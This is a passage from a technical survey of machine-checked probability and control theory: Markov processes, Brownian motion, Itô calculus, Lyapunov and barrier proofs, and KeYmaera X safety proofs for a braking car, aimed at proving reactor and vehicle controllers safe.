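5. Extend these probabilities to all events by Carathéodory's theorem. This requires that a shrinking sequence of such events with empty intersection has probabilities tending to 0. Suppose they stayed above some ε > 0. Then some $x_1$ keeps the conditional probabilities above ε, then some $x_2$ does, and so on. The resulting path lies in every event of the sequence, so the intersection wasn't empty.

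The argument makes no assumption about the state spaces. Marion had trouble with the composition in step 2, which textbooks write with three dots. In Lean, $(X\times Y)\times Z$ and $X\times(Y\times Z)$ are different types, so even the statement that composition is associative doesn't make sense without a conversion. Marion solved this by having every intermediate kernel go from paths up to $a$ to paths up to $b$, copying the part that is already known. Mathlib contains the theorem, along with a proof that the expected value of a quantity, given the path up to time $b$, is its expectation under the process restarted from that path. If all the kernels are constant, the construction gives an infinite sequence of independent random variables, and Marion extended this to arbitrary families.

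### Decision processes

A Markov decision process has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, and a kernel κ from $S\times A$ to $S$, usually with a reward $r$ and a discount factor γ below 1. A policy π picks an action in each state. Its value, the expected discounted sum of future rewards, satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V_\pi(s)=r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\int V_\pi(s')\,\kappa(s,\pi(s))(ds').$$

Mathlib supplies Markov kernels, and *TorchLean* (2026), a downstream library, uses them to define Markov decision processes on general measurable spaces. It also has a finite version, and its worked example is a small grid in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. Trajectories can come from an outside simulator, in which case Lean checks that the data has the right form but not whether the simulator resembles the world.

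Discounted value is also the wrong quantity for the reactor. With γ = 0.99 per second, a runaway after one hour counts for about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of what it would count for now. The sentence about the reactor concerns the undiscounted probability of staying safe. If $p_n(s)$ is the chance of remaining in the safe set for $n$ more steps, then $p_0$ is 1 on safe states and 0 elsewhere, and

$$p_{n+1}(s)=\mathbf 1_{\text{safe}}(s)\int p_n(s')\,\kappa(s,\pi(s))(ds').$$

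One can state this recursion in Mathlib today, and induction on $n$ handles it because the reactor's target covers a fixed number of steps.

### Brownian motion

Discrete steps suit a controller that reads its sensor once a second. For noise that acts at every instant, the basic model is Brownian motion. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a process whose paths are continuous with probability one and whose values at any finite set of times $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are jointly Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance $\min(t_i,t_j)$. Proving that such a process exists takes considerable work.

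They start with the Gaussian distributions for finite sets of times. These are consistent in the same sense as in Marion's third step, so the Kolmogorov extension theorem extends them to one probability measure on all functions of time. Unlike the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, it handles uncountably many times, but it requires some regularity of the state space, which the real numbers have.

The measure given by the Kolmogorov extension theorem is too coarse for a safety claim, because each of its events can depend on only countably many times. "The path is continuous" is not such an event. For example, a temperature could be constant except at one instant each day, chosen uniformly at random, when it jumps by 100 degrees and exceeds a safety limit. At any time fixed in advance, the jump has probability zero, so the finite-dimensional distributions are the same as those of a constant temperature,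 even though the limit is exceeded every day.

The Kolmogorov-Chentsov theorem rules this out. In its simplest form it supposes that there are constants $p,M>0$ and $q>1$ with

$$\mathbb E\big[|X_s-X_t|^p\big]\le M\,|t-s|^q\quad\text{for all } s,t\in[0,1].$$

Suppose there are constants $C, p > 0$ and $q > 1$ such that $\mathbb{E}|X_t - X_s|^p \le C|t-s|^q$ for all times $s$ and $t$. Then some process $Y$ agrees with $X$ at each fixed time with probability one and has continuous paths. The usual proof bounds the chance of a large step between neighbouring points of a grid with spacing $2^{-n}$. These chances have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many grids contain a large step. The path is therefore continuous on the grid points, and $Y$ extends it to all other times. For Brownian motion the fourth moment of an increment is $3(t-s)^2$, so the condition holds with $p=4$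 and $q=2$. Degenne and colleagues formalized a more general version, for times in a metric space that a limited number of small balls can cover.

In December 2025, part of the code was in Mathlib, and the group was moving the rest over from its own repository. A year later, Mathlib has the definition of pre-Brownian motion, which is Brownian motion without the requirement that paths be continuous, but the construction of Brownian motion is still in a downstream repository. The group left the strong Markov property for later. This property means that Brownian motion starts afresh at a random time, such as the moment when the temperature first reaches some level. Proofs about alarms and shutdowns tend to use it.

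### The Itô integral

If $B$ is Brownian motion and φ says how strongly noise acts at each moment, the accumulated effect should be $\int\varphi\,dB$. No ordinary integral works, because the paths of $B$ are too rough. Coelho (2026), in *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion*, follows the standard way round. Start with a simple φ, which takes a value $\xi_k$ known at time $t_k$ and keeps it until $t_{k+1}$. The integral is then the sum of the terms $\xi_k(B_{t_{k+1}}-B_{t_k})$. Each $\xi_k$ is independent of the increment after it, so the cross terms average to zero, and

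$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\int_0^T\varphi\,dB\Big)^2\Big]=\mathbb E\int_0^T\varphi_s^2\,ds.$$

By the Itô isometry, the integral preserves size, so it extends uniquely from simple integrands to everything they can approximate. Most of the work was proving that simple integrands can approximate every square-integrable φ that uses only past information.

For φ = $B$ the result is $\tfrac12(B_T^2-B_0^2-T)$, with an extra $-T/2$ that ordinary calculus doesn't have. It is there because the squared increments of $B$ add up to $T$, and a finer partition doesn't make them vanish. Itô's formula gives the same correction for other functions:

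$$f(B_T)-f(B_0)=\int_0^T f'(B_s)\,dB_s+\tfrac12\int_0^T f''(B_s)\,ds.$$

In June, Coelho's version of Itô's formula required $f$ to have bounded derivatives, which excluded even $f(x)=x^2$. Coelho believed the work was the first to formalize the Itô integral and Itô's formula in any proof assistant.

*A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) describes, as of November, the larger downstream library that contains the calculus. The calculus no longer requires bounded derivatives. The library also includes Lévy's characterization, by which any continuous process starting at 0 is a Brownian motion if both it and its square minus $t$ are local martingales (martingales when stopped at suitable times). It includes Girsanov's theorem only for bounded drifts. The theorem turns a Brownian motion with drift into one without by reweighting the probabilities.

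A stochastic differential equation $dX=b(X)\,dt+\sigma(X)\,dB$ is shorthand for an integral equation, in which $X_t$ is the starting value plus $\int_0^t b(X)\,ds$ plus $\int_0^t\sigma(X)\,dB$. Coelho proves that there is exactly one square-integrable solution over any length of time if $b$ and $\sigma$ are Lipschitz, which means that their values change at most in proportion to the change in $X$. This isn't enough for a day in the reactor, because over a long horizon the solution is only an equivalence class of functions with no continuous path, so one cannot yet ask whether the path stays below $T_{\max}$ at every instant. The library gives continuous paths only on short horizons, those with $TL_b+\sqrt T L_\sigma<1$, where $T$ here is the length of the horizon and $L_b$ and $L_\sigma$ are the Lipschitz constants. With, say, $L_b=1$ and $L_\sigma=0.5$ and time in hours, that is about 37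 minutes. On paper one would restart the equation at the end of each stretch and join the pieces. The reaction term $k\,c\,e^{-M/T}$ is another obstacle, because it responds more strongly to temperature the larger $c$ is, and so is not Lipschitz in the concentration and temperature together.

Of the library's 804 catalogued results, Coelho counts 766 as proved in full, 18 as restatements of theorems from Mathlib or the Brownian motion package, and 20 as "reduced cores" that prove less than their names suggest. Eleven of the 20 include the textbook conclusion as an assumption in a structure, so the proof only extracts it. These include the general Girsanov theorem, the two-dimensional Itô formula (relevant to the stirred reactor, which has two quantities, $c$ and $T$) and five theorems on Markov chains, among them uniqueness of the long-run distribution and convergence to it. The library also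 assumes that processes with sudden jumps exist. A reactor proof that models a valve sticking at a random moment would depend on that assumption.

Coelho wrote the library with an AI assistant, and automatic checks reject unproved steps and extra axioms. A faulty theorem about the convergence of option prices on a tree with $n$ steps passed all of these checks. It assumed that, for every $n$, the tree allows no riskless profit. This assumption fails at $n=0$, where the step size is $T/0$, which Lean takes to be 0. The theorem therefore applied to no market until someone read the statement and restricted the assumption to $n\ge1$.

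### Isabelle and Rocq

Johannes Hölzl had formalized Markov chains and Markov decision processes in Isabelle by 2017, when he added the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem for processes with the same state space at every time. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) adds rewards to finite decision processes, derives the Bellman equation from first principles and proves that, with a discount factor below one, a single policy is best from every state. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proves that the optimal value is the only fixed point of the corresponding Bellman operator. In Rocq, *CertRL* (2020) formalizes convergence proofs for value iteration and policy iteration, two standard ways of computing a good policy.

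When Ying and Degenne wrote, Isabelle and HOL4 had little on martingales beyond the definition, while a Rocq project had already proved Doob's almost-everywhere convergence theorem. Ying and Degenne describe their proof of the $L^1$ convergence theorem as the first in any system. *A Formalization of Martingales in Isabelle/HOL* (2023) took Mathlib's version as its main motivation, and criticized it for requiring finite measures in most lemmas and for its treatment of predictable processes, whose next value can be known one step ahead.

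| | Lean | Isabelle/HOL | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation, martingales | in Mathlib | yes | yes, with almost-everywhere convergence |
| Process from its kernels | in Mathlib | yes | infinite products of measures |
| Decision processes | downstream | yes, with optimal policies | yes, with solution algorithms |
| Brownian motion | downstream, partly in Mathlib | in progress at the end of 2025 | not found |
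| Itô integral, stochastic differential equations | downstream | not found | not found |

### A failure rate of one in a million per second

Suppose a system fails in any given second with probability $p=10^{-6}$, independently of the other seconds. The chance that it gets through $n$ seconds is $(1-p)^n$. For a day, $n$ = 86,400, and the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{86400}\approx 0.0828,$$

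or about 8.3%. A rate that sounds tiny gives a failure roughly every twelve days.

In Lean, Marion's infinite product supplies the probability space, with one factor for each second, and the probability of "no failure in the first $n$ seconds" is a product of $n$ equal numbers. The arithmetic needs a little care, since $(1-10^{-6})^{86400}$ is a fraction whose numerator has 518,400 digits. It is easier to trap the answer between two simple expressions,

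$$1-e^{-np}\;\le\;1-(1-p)^n\;\le\;np.$$

The left side follows from $1-p\le e^{-p}$ and the right side from Bernoulli's inequality, and Mathlib has both. These bounds place the daily risk between 8.27% and 8.64%.

The upper bound doesn't need independence at all:

```lean
theorem failure_bound {Ω : Type*} [MeasurableSpace Ω]
    (P : Measure Ω) (fail : ℕ → Set Ω) (p : ENNReal)
    (h : ∀ k, P (fail k) ≤ p) (n : ℕ) :
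    P (⋃ k ∈ Finset.range n, fail k) ≤ n * p := by
  sorry
```

`fail k` is the event that the system fails in second `k`, and `ENNReal` is the type of non-negative numbers with infinity added, in which Lean's measures take their values. Mathlib's lemma `measure_biUnion_finset_le` bounds the probability of a finite union by the sum of the events' probabilities. Applying it and then bounding each term by `p` replaces the `sorry`. The reactor's target requires $p$ to be at most about 1.2 in 100 billion per second, the same limit as for errors in the world model. Assuming that failures in different seconds are independent would barely change this limit, since the exact formula gives the same figure to six digits.

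Failures in real machines are rarely independent. For example, a worn pump that faltered a minute ago is more likely to falter now. The theorem still applies if `h` holds for the overall probability of failure in each second. With a controller in the loop, one proves `h` from the kernels by showing that the chance of failing in the next second is at most $p$ after every possible history, then averaging over histories. Both the theorem and this proof need only results in Mathlib, but the value of $p$ has to come from the world model.

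### Control in continuous time

With control, the equation becomes $dX=b(X,u)\,dt+\sigma(X,u)\,dB$, where $u$ is the valve setting and depends on the sensor readings so far. If the controller acts once a second, $u$ is constant between actions, and the whole day can be described by a sequence of one-second equations. Marion's theorem could join them if someone first proves that the distribution of the path over the next second is a measurable function of its starting point. Coelho does not report this measurability result.

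A barrier argument would avoid solving the equation. It uses a non-negative function $V$ that is at least 1 wherever the temperature is too high and whose expected value never rises along the process. The chance of ever reaching the unsafe region is then at most the starting value of $V$. Itô's formula shows that $V$ doesn't rise on average, and a maximal inequality like Doob's then gives the bound. In one dimension, Lean has most of what this proof needs, but no one appears to have combined the results for a controlled system.

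Finding the best controller, rather than checking a given one, normally requires solving a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, a partial differential equation for the optimal value. The closest result in Coelho's library comes from a model of market making, in which a dealer keeps adjusting prices. For one asset, a quadratic function solves an approximate version of the equation whenever its coefficients solve certain ordinary differential equations. The library does not cover the true optimal value.

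### Uncertain probabilities

A world model in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues can return a set of probability distributions instead of one. Some reasoning about such sets needs no new mathematics, because a Lean theorem can begin "for every kernel in this set". `failure_bound` already has this form, since it holds for every `P` that satisfies `h`.

When a transition probability is known only to lie in a set, a formal statement has to specify whether the probability is fixed or can change from step to step. Suppose the chance that a good day follows a good day is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9. After a good day, the largest possible chance of one more good day and then a bad one is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if a single unknown number applies to both days, and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 if the number can change from one day to the next. Both are reasonable models of ignorance. Mathlib can express either,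 because Marion's kernels can differ from step to step and depend on the history.

Reasoning about the worst case is harder. Coelho has one relevant theorem, about coherent risk measures. These rules assign a number to a risky position and satisfy a few axioms, such as that the risk of two combined positions never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. The theorem shows that on a finite space, every such rule is the worst expected loss over some set of probability distributions. It covers a single moment, but a reactor needs a version for processes, with a recursion like the one for $p_n$ that chooses the worst kernel anew at every step. Because the worst kernel depends on the state, this version would also need a proof that the kernel can be chosen measurably. Coelho had to assume a measurable choice of this sort in the library's general theorem on markets without riskless profit. I found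 no formalization of a worst-case theory for processes in any proof assistant.

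## Can controllers of moving systems be proved safe?

Many small systems can be proved safe if there is no noise. Researchers have machine-checked controllers for cars, trains and an inverted pendulum, mostly in Rocq, KeYmaera X or KeYmaera X's predecessor. KeYmaera X is a prover for machines that combine continuous motion with decisions by a computer. Mathlib has theorems on whether a differential equation has a solution, but no theory of whether the solution settles down or stays out of a forbidden region. A library built on Mathlib began to supply one only in 2026.

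### Solutions of differential equations

An ordinary differential equation $\dot x=f(t,x)$ gives the velocity of a system at each time and state. A solution is a curve $x(t)$ that has this velocity at every moment. Picard and Lindelöf's theorem says when one exists, and Mathlib's *Picard-Lindelöf (Cauchy-Lipschitz) Theorem*, a page of the library's documentation, lists the exact hypotheses. They concern a ball of radius $a$ around a point $x_0$ and a time interval around the starting time:

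- $f$ is Lipschitz in $x$ on the ball, with constant $K$.
- $f$ is continuous in $t$.
- The speed $|f|$ is at most $L$ on the ball.
- $L\tau\le a-r$, where τ is the longest time the solution has to run in either direction.

Every starting point within $r$ of $x_0$ then has a solution over the whole interval. The last condition keeps the solution in the ball, since at speed $L$ it travels at most $a-r$ in time $τ$.

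The proof rewrites the equation as $x(t)=x(t_0)+\int_{t_0}^t f(s,x(s))\,ds$. Substituting any curve for $x$ on the right-hand side gives a new curve, and the proof repeats this substitution. After $n$ rounds, the distance between two curves is at most $(K\tau)^n/n!$ times the original distance. For $K\tau=3$, this factor is 1.01 after six rounds and 0.43 after seven, so seven rounds together form a contraction. The Banach fixed-point theorem then gives a curve that the substitution leaves unchanged, which is the solution.

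The theorem guarantees a solution only near the starting time. For example, the equation $\dot x=x^2$ with $x(0)=1$ has the solution $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t=1$, but the theorem guarantees it only up to $t=0.25$. Within distance $a$ of the starting point, the speed can reach $(1+a)^2$, so the solution is certain to stay within that distance only until time $a/(1+a)^2$, which is at most $0.25$. A thermal runaway resembles this equation, so a proof about the reactor's behavior over 24 hours has to show that the solution exists for all 24 hours.

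Uniqueness comes from Grönwall's inequality. Yin and Kudryashov (2026), in *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean*, describe the version in Mathlib. If two curves start δ apart and their velocities miss the equation by at most ε in total, then

$$|x(t)-y(t)|\le \delta e^{Kt}+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\left(e^{Kt}-1\right).$$

If δ and ε are both zero, the curves coincide. This proof of uniqueness works however the solution was found, unlike the Isabelle proofs, which get uniqueness from the fixed-point argument.

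The inequality also bounds the effect of an error in the model, but only loosely over long times. With $K=2$ per hour, $e^{Kt}$ reaches about $7\times10^{20}$ after a day, so an initial error of a billionth of a degree gives a bound of several hundred billion degrees. The bound holds for every system with that $K$, so it doesn't account for cooling that pulls trajectories back together.

A flow is the map from a starting point and an elapsed time to the resulting state. Mathlib's *Existence and uniqueness of solutions to ODEs* includes theorems that the local flow is continuous in both and Lipschitz in the starting point. Yin and Kudryashov extended the theory to manifolds, which are curved spaces such as the set of orientations of a drone. They prove that solutions on compact manifolds, including the set of orientations, exist for all time. Their work is about 2,500 lines, some in Mathlib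 and some still under review in February. At that point they were still working on a proof that the flow is differentiable in the starting point, which Isabelle already had for ordinary finite-dimensional space.

In *existence of local flows*, a thread from early 2025, Yin wrote that formalizing these proofs had exposed many errors in the textbook. He also complained that Lean repeatedly required proofs that functions were integrable and had no good tactics for showing that a time lies in an interval, steps that come up throughout controller proofs.

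Mathlib also has some ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages, including Poincaré's recurrence theorem and von Neumann's mean ergodic theorem. These are less useful for safety because a reactor with an acceptable average temperature can still briefly get hot enough to explode.

### Is global existence really missing?

Mathlib has a *Uniform time lemma for the global existence of integral curves*, which shows that if every point has a solution lasting at least some shared minimum time, then every point has a solution for all time. In *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, Doll and Shames (2026) therefore overstate the problem. They write that Mathlib lacks global existence results for differential equations, and conclude that nobody can currently give a gap-free Lean proof about the stability of a differential equation's rest points.

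The lemma is enough to prove that solutions exist for all time when $f$ is smooth, doesn't depend on time, and has one Lipschitz constant $K>0$ everywhere. On a ball of radius $a=|f(x_0)|/K+1$ around $x_0$, the speed is at most $|f(x_0)|+Ka$, which is less than $2Ka$. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem then gives a solution for time $1/(2K)$ from every starting point, and the lemma extends it to all time.

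Many systems, including the reactor, have no such constant, but their trajectories stay in a bounded region. One can then multiply $f$ by a smooth function that is 1 on the region and 0 far away. The modified equation has solutions for all time, and any solution that stays in the region also solves the original equation. A Lean user has to assemble this argument by hand, which takes a modest amount of work. In October 2026, *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) came with Lean proofs about the stability of rest points that depend only on Lean's standard axioms.

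*Ordinary Differential Equations* (Immler, 2026) provides local and global existence theorems and flows for Isabelle. The library defines the maximal existence interval as the union of all time intervals on which a solution exists. For $\dot x=x^2$ with $x(0)=1$, this interval is $(-\infty,1)$.

### Lyapunov functions

A rest point $x_*$ is stable if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory that starts within δ of $x_*$ stays within ε of it. It is asymptotically stable if nearby trajectories also converge to it. Lyapunov's method proves this without solving the equation. It needs a continuous function $V$ that is zero at $x_*$, positive elsewhere, and non-increasing along trajectories. If $V$ is differentiable, the last condition follows from

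$$\dot V(x)=\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)\le 0,$$

which mentions only the equation and not its solution.

For a pendulum with friction, let φ be the angle from the hanging position and ω the angular speed. In scaled units $\dot\varphi=\omega$ and $\dot\omega=-\sin\varphi-c\,\omega$, with $c>0$. Take the energy $V=\tfrac12\omega^2+1-\cos\varphi$. Then

$$\dot V=\omega(-\sin\varphi-c\,\omega)+\omega\sin\varphi=-c\,\omega^2\le0,$$

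so the hanging position is stable.

Doll and Shames's theorem is more general than the textbook one. Its state space can be any metric space, and its time can be continuous or advance in steps. The stable object can be a point or a set $K$, such as a range of acceptable temperatures. The theorem assumes that $V$ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing along trajectories, and that it is zero exactly on $K$. It also assumes that for some $\delta_0>0$ the set where $V\le\delta_0$ is compact. The proof has two steps:

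1. Every neighbourhood of $K$ contains one of the sets $\{V\le\delta\}$. Otherwise there would be a sequence of points outside the neighbourhood with $V$ tending to 0. By compactness, some of them would converge to a point where $V=0$, which lies in $K$, and the sequence would have to enter the neighbourhood.
2. Since $V$ never increases, a trajectory that starts in $\{V\le\delta\}$ stays there, and therefore stays in the neighbourhood.

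This proof doesn't require the state to move continuously, so the theorem also covers systems that jump. Jumps are why compactness matters. If $V(x)=x^2/(1+x^4)$ and a controller makes the state jump from 0.1 to 100, $V$ falls from about 0.01 to 0.0001 even though the state is now far from 0. The compactness hypothesis excludes this $V$ because $V$ also tends to 0 at infinity.

For the pendulum, if φ is a real number, $V$ is also zero at 2π, 4π and so on, so the set where $V\le\delta_0$ is never compact. Treating φ as a point on a circle fixes this, and the theorem allows it.

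The pendulum's $V$ doesn't strictly decrease, because $\dot V=0$ whenever ω = 0, as happens at the end of each swing. Lyapunov's theorem therefore shows that the pendulum stays near the bottom but not that it comes to rest. By LaSalle's invariance principle, a trajectory confined to a compact set approaches the largest set of states from which the system can remain in $\{\dot V=0\}$ forever. If ω stays 0, then $\sin\varphi=0$, so the only such states are hanging straight down and balancing upright. A pendulum that stays near the bottom therefore approaches the hanging state.

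Cohen and Rouhling's Rocq proof of LaSalle's principle was a step towards verifying control of an inverted pendulum on a cart, a standard test for controllers. In 2018, Rouhling completed a Rocq proof for a swing-up controller, which pumps energy into the pendulum until its motion approaches a path through the upright position. In practice, a second controller has to take over there to keep the pendulum upright. Doll and Shames have since redone the proof of LaSalle's principle in Lean, using Cohen and Rouhling's argument, and it is now in a downstream Lean library.

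For a complicated system, finding $V$ is the hard part. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* shows that no algorithm can decide for every system whether the origin is stable and attracts all trajectories, even when every component of $f$ is a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree. The accompanying Lean code also reduces the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) to Lyapunov stability. A library can check a proposed $V$, but it can't provide a tactic that always finds one.

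### Feedback loops

The other half of Doll and Shames's library treats a controller and a machine as two boxes that turn input signals into output signals. A box has gain γ if its output is at most γ times as large as its input, plus a constant. By the small-gain theorem, a loop of two boxes with gains $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ is stable if $\gamma_1\gamma_2<1$. Ignoring the constants, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the disturbances entering at the two boxes, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the inputs that the boxes receive. Then

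$$\|u_1\|\le\|e_1\|+\gamma_2\|u_2\|,\qquad \|u_2\|\le\|e_2\|+\gamma_1\|u_1\|.$$

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives $(1-\gamma_1\gamma_2)\|u_1\|\le\|e_1\|+\gamma_2\|e_2\|$. With gains of 2 and 0.4, the loop amplifies a disturbance at the first box at most fivefold.

The usual theorem assumes that the loop has exactly one response to each disturbance. Doll and Shames drop this assumption, which makes the proof simpler and the theorem more general. Their version bounds every response that exists but doesn't guarantee that one exists, so anyone using it in a safety proof has to prove existence separately.

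Connecting the two halves of the library also requires Carathéodory's existence theorem, which Mathlib lacks and Doll and Shames plan to add. The theorem covers differential equations whose right-hand side changes abruptly in time, as happens when a controller moves a valve. Their worked examples are still small, such as $\dot x=-rx$ and a mechanical system resting at its point of lowest energy. Mejari and colleagues list two more Lean repositories from 2026, Gokhale and Bullo's *Lean for Control* and Forgione's *Control Theory in Lean*.

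### Barrier certificates

Safety is often easier to prove than stability. The reactor doesn't have to settle at a target temperature as long as it never exceeds the limit. A barrier certificate is a differentiable function $B$ of the state with

$$B\le0\ \text{on all starting states},\qquad B>0\ \text{on all unsafe states},\qquad \nabla B\cdot f\le0\ \text{everywhere}.$$

Along any trajectory, $B$ starts at or below 0 and never increases, so the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state.

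The last condition is stricter than necessary, since only trajectories about to cross the barrier matter. But requiring $\nabla B\cdot f\le0$ only where $B=0$ is too weak. If $\dot x=1$ and $B=x^3$, the derivative $3x^2$ is 0 at $x=0$, so the weaker condition holds, yet a trajectory from $x=-1$ crosses into positive values. It is enough to require either $\nabla B\cdot f<0$ where $B=0$, or $\nabla B\cdot f\le\lambda B$ everywhere for some constant λ. In the second case, $e^{-\lambda t}B$ never increases, so $B$ can't become positive.

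Neither Mathlib's existence and uniqueness pages nor Doll and Shames's paper contains a theorem named after barrier certificates. Mathlib already has the main step in proving one, that a differentiable function whose derivative is never positive is non-increasing (`antitone_of_deriv_nonpos`). The version for systems with noise also needs Itô's formula and a maximal inequality.

For the perfectly stirred reactor, the barrier can be the temperature limit itself. The concentration $c$ can't rise above 1 if it starts below, because at $c=1$ the equation gives $\dot c=-k\,e^{-M/T}<0$. If the temperature reaches $T_{\max}$, it then has to fall whenever the coolant flow satisfies

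$$u>\frac{k\,e^{-M/T_{\max}}+(T_f-T_{\max})/\theta}{\gamma\,(T_{\max}-T_c)}.$$

The inequality is strict, so the temperature can't cross the limit. The condition is pessimistic because it assumes the highest possible concentration, and a small pump might not meet it. A better barrier would depend on both $c$ and $T$. The proof also needs a safety margin to cover the one second between valve settings.

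### Computing where a trajectory can go

If no one can find a barrier, a computer can enclose the trajectories instead. Immler's Isabelle library contains programs that do this. They use a Runge-Kutta method to advance a set of states by a small time step, then enlarge the result by a bound on the error. When the set grows too large, they split it.

Plain intervals lose too much information for this. If $x$ is in $[0,1]$, interval arithmetic puts $x-x$ in $[-1,1]$. Immler uses affine arithmetic, which records that both terms depend on the same unknown and gives 0.

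The hardest test was the Lorenz system,

$$\dot x=10(y-x),\qquad \dot y=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \dot z=xy-\tfrac83z,$$

the standard example of chaos. In 1999 Warwick Tucker proved that its trajectories really do behave chaotically. Part of his proof was a computer calculation. It covered a region of the plane $z=27$ with small rectangles, followed each until it returned to the plane, and checked where it landed and how much it had stretched. A bug in the program could have invalidated the proof. In 2018 Immler certified these computations with an algorithm whose correctness he had proved in Isabelle. The other part of Tucker's argument, an analysis of the motion near the origin, was outside the verification.

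A solver that can follow chaotic trajectories closely enough for Tucker's proof should also be able to solve two reactor equations over one-second intervals. The obstacle for Lean users is that this solver is written in Isabelle.

### A logic for hybrid systems

André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic for hybrid systems, and KeYmaera X is its prover. In this logic one writes the machine as a short program. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) lists the program constructs:

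| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | set `x` to the value of `e` |
| `x := *` | set `x` to any value |
| `?P` | continue only if `P` is true |
| `x' = f(x) & Q` | follow the differential equation for any length of time, while `Q` stays true |
| `α; β` | run `α`, then `β` |
| `α ∪ β` | run either one |
| `α*` | repeat `α` any number of times |

The formula $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ is true after every run of $\alpha$. Because the differential equation can stop at any moment, $P$ must be true at every instant along the way. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also defines $\langle\alpha\rangle P$, which means that at least one run ends with $P$ true.

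Differential invariants handle the continuous part. The property $p\ge0$ holds throughout a motion if it holds at the start and the derivative of $p$, with each $x'$ replaced by $f(x)$, is non-negative wherever $Q$ holds. For circular motion, $x'=-y$ and $y'=x$, the derivative of $x^2+y^2$ is $2x(-y)+2y(x)=0$, so the distance from the centre never changes. This proof does not require the solution of the equations, which involves sines and cosines.

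Some true properties can't be proved with this rule alone. If $x'=-x$ and $x$ starts positive, it stays positive, but its derivative is negative. The proof can add a differential ghost, a new variable $y$ with $y'=y/2$ and a starting value chosen so that $xy^2=1$. The derivative of $xy^2$ is $-xy^2+2xy\cdot\tfrac y2=0$, so $xy^2$ stays 1 and $x$ must be positive. A third tool, the differential cut, lets users prove an auxiliary fact and then add it to $Q$. *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016) turned all three into individual axioms, so users have to trust only a small part of the prover.

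These steps leave a statement about real numbers, sums, products and inequalities. A procedure can decide whether any such statement is true, and *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) describes how proofs in the logic use that procedure.

### Stopping in time

Suppose a car drives at $v=20$ m/s towards an obstacle. It can brake at $b=5$ m/s² and accelerate at up to $A=2$ m/s². If it brakes at once, it stops after $v^2/2b=40$ m. But the controller only decides every $T=0.1$ s. If it decides to accelerate, it has to live with that decision until the next cycle. With the obstacle at position $m$ and the car at $x$, the program is

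$$\Big(\big((?\textit{room};\,a:=A)\cup a:=-b\big);\ t:=0;\ \{x'=v,\,v'=a,\,t'=1\ \&\ v\ge0\wedge t\le T\}\Big)^*$$

where *room* is the test that still has to be worked out. The claim is that $x\le m$ after every run.

To find the invariant, ask which states are safe if the car brakes from now on. It needs $v^2/2b\le m-x$, which is the same as

$$D:=2b(m-x)-v^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

While the car brakes, $D'=-2bv-2v(-b)=0$, so $D$ is a differential invariant. While it accelerates, $D'=-2bv-2vA=-2(A+b)v$. Since $v$ is the rate at which $x$ changes, $D$ falls by exactly $2(A+b)$ for every metre travelled. In one cycle the car travels at most $vT+\tfrac12AT^2$. It may accelerate if $D$ can absorb this loss, and dividing by $2b$ gives the test *room*:

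$$m-x\ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2b}+\Big(\frac Ab+1\Big)\Big(vT+\frac A2T^2\Big).$$

At 20 m/s the right-hand side is $40+1.4\times2.01\approx42.8$ m. The extra 2.8 m is the 2.01 m the car covers before it can brake, plus 0.8 m of added braking distance because it is then going 20.2 m/s.

A vehicle whose controller used the 40 m rule would sometimes crash. At 40.5 m from the obstacle, the controller would accelerate because the distance was more than 40 m. A tenth of a second later, the vehicle would be 38.49 m away at 20.2 m/s. It would need 40.8 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 4.8 m/s.

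The proof in KeYmaera X follows the derivation. It shows by induction over the loop that $D\ge0$ and $v\ge0$ hold after every cycle, and $D\ge0$ implies $x\le m$. The condition $t\le T$ allows shorter cycles, so the proof still applies if the clock drifts, as long as no cycle exceeds 0.1 s. Replacing $a:=A$ with $a:=*$ followed by the test $-b\le a\le A$ extends the theorem to any controller that stays within these limits, including a neural network.

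The model has a flaw that the prover won't report. Once the car has stopped, braking would make $v$ negative, which the condition $v\ge0$ forbids, so no time can pass. If the obstacle is too close for the car to accelerate again, time in the model can never advance. The safety claim is still correct here, but $[\alpha]P$ is true for any program with no runs, even if the real machine is unsafe. A realistic model adds the option of standing still and uses the right value of $b$. On a wet road with $b=4$ m/s², the same manoeuvre takes about 53 m.

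In Lean, the central calculation is a single identity:

```lean
example (m x v a b t : ℝ) :
    2*b*(m - (x + v*t + a*t^2/2)) - (v + a*t)^2
      = (2*b*(m - x) - v^2) - 2*(a + b)*(v*t + a*t^2/2) := by
  ring
```

The left side is $D$ after time $t$ at constant acceleration `a`. Setting `a` to `-b` gives the braking case, and setting it to `A` gives the accelerating case. The user still has to show that constant acceleration produces these positions and speeds, define the control loop as a recursion, and run the induction. None of this is hard for a car on a straight road. If the differential equation had no explicit solution, the user would have to use Mathlib's calculus library to prove equivalents of the differential invariant and differential cut rules.

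### From the proof to the code

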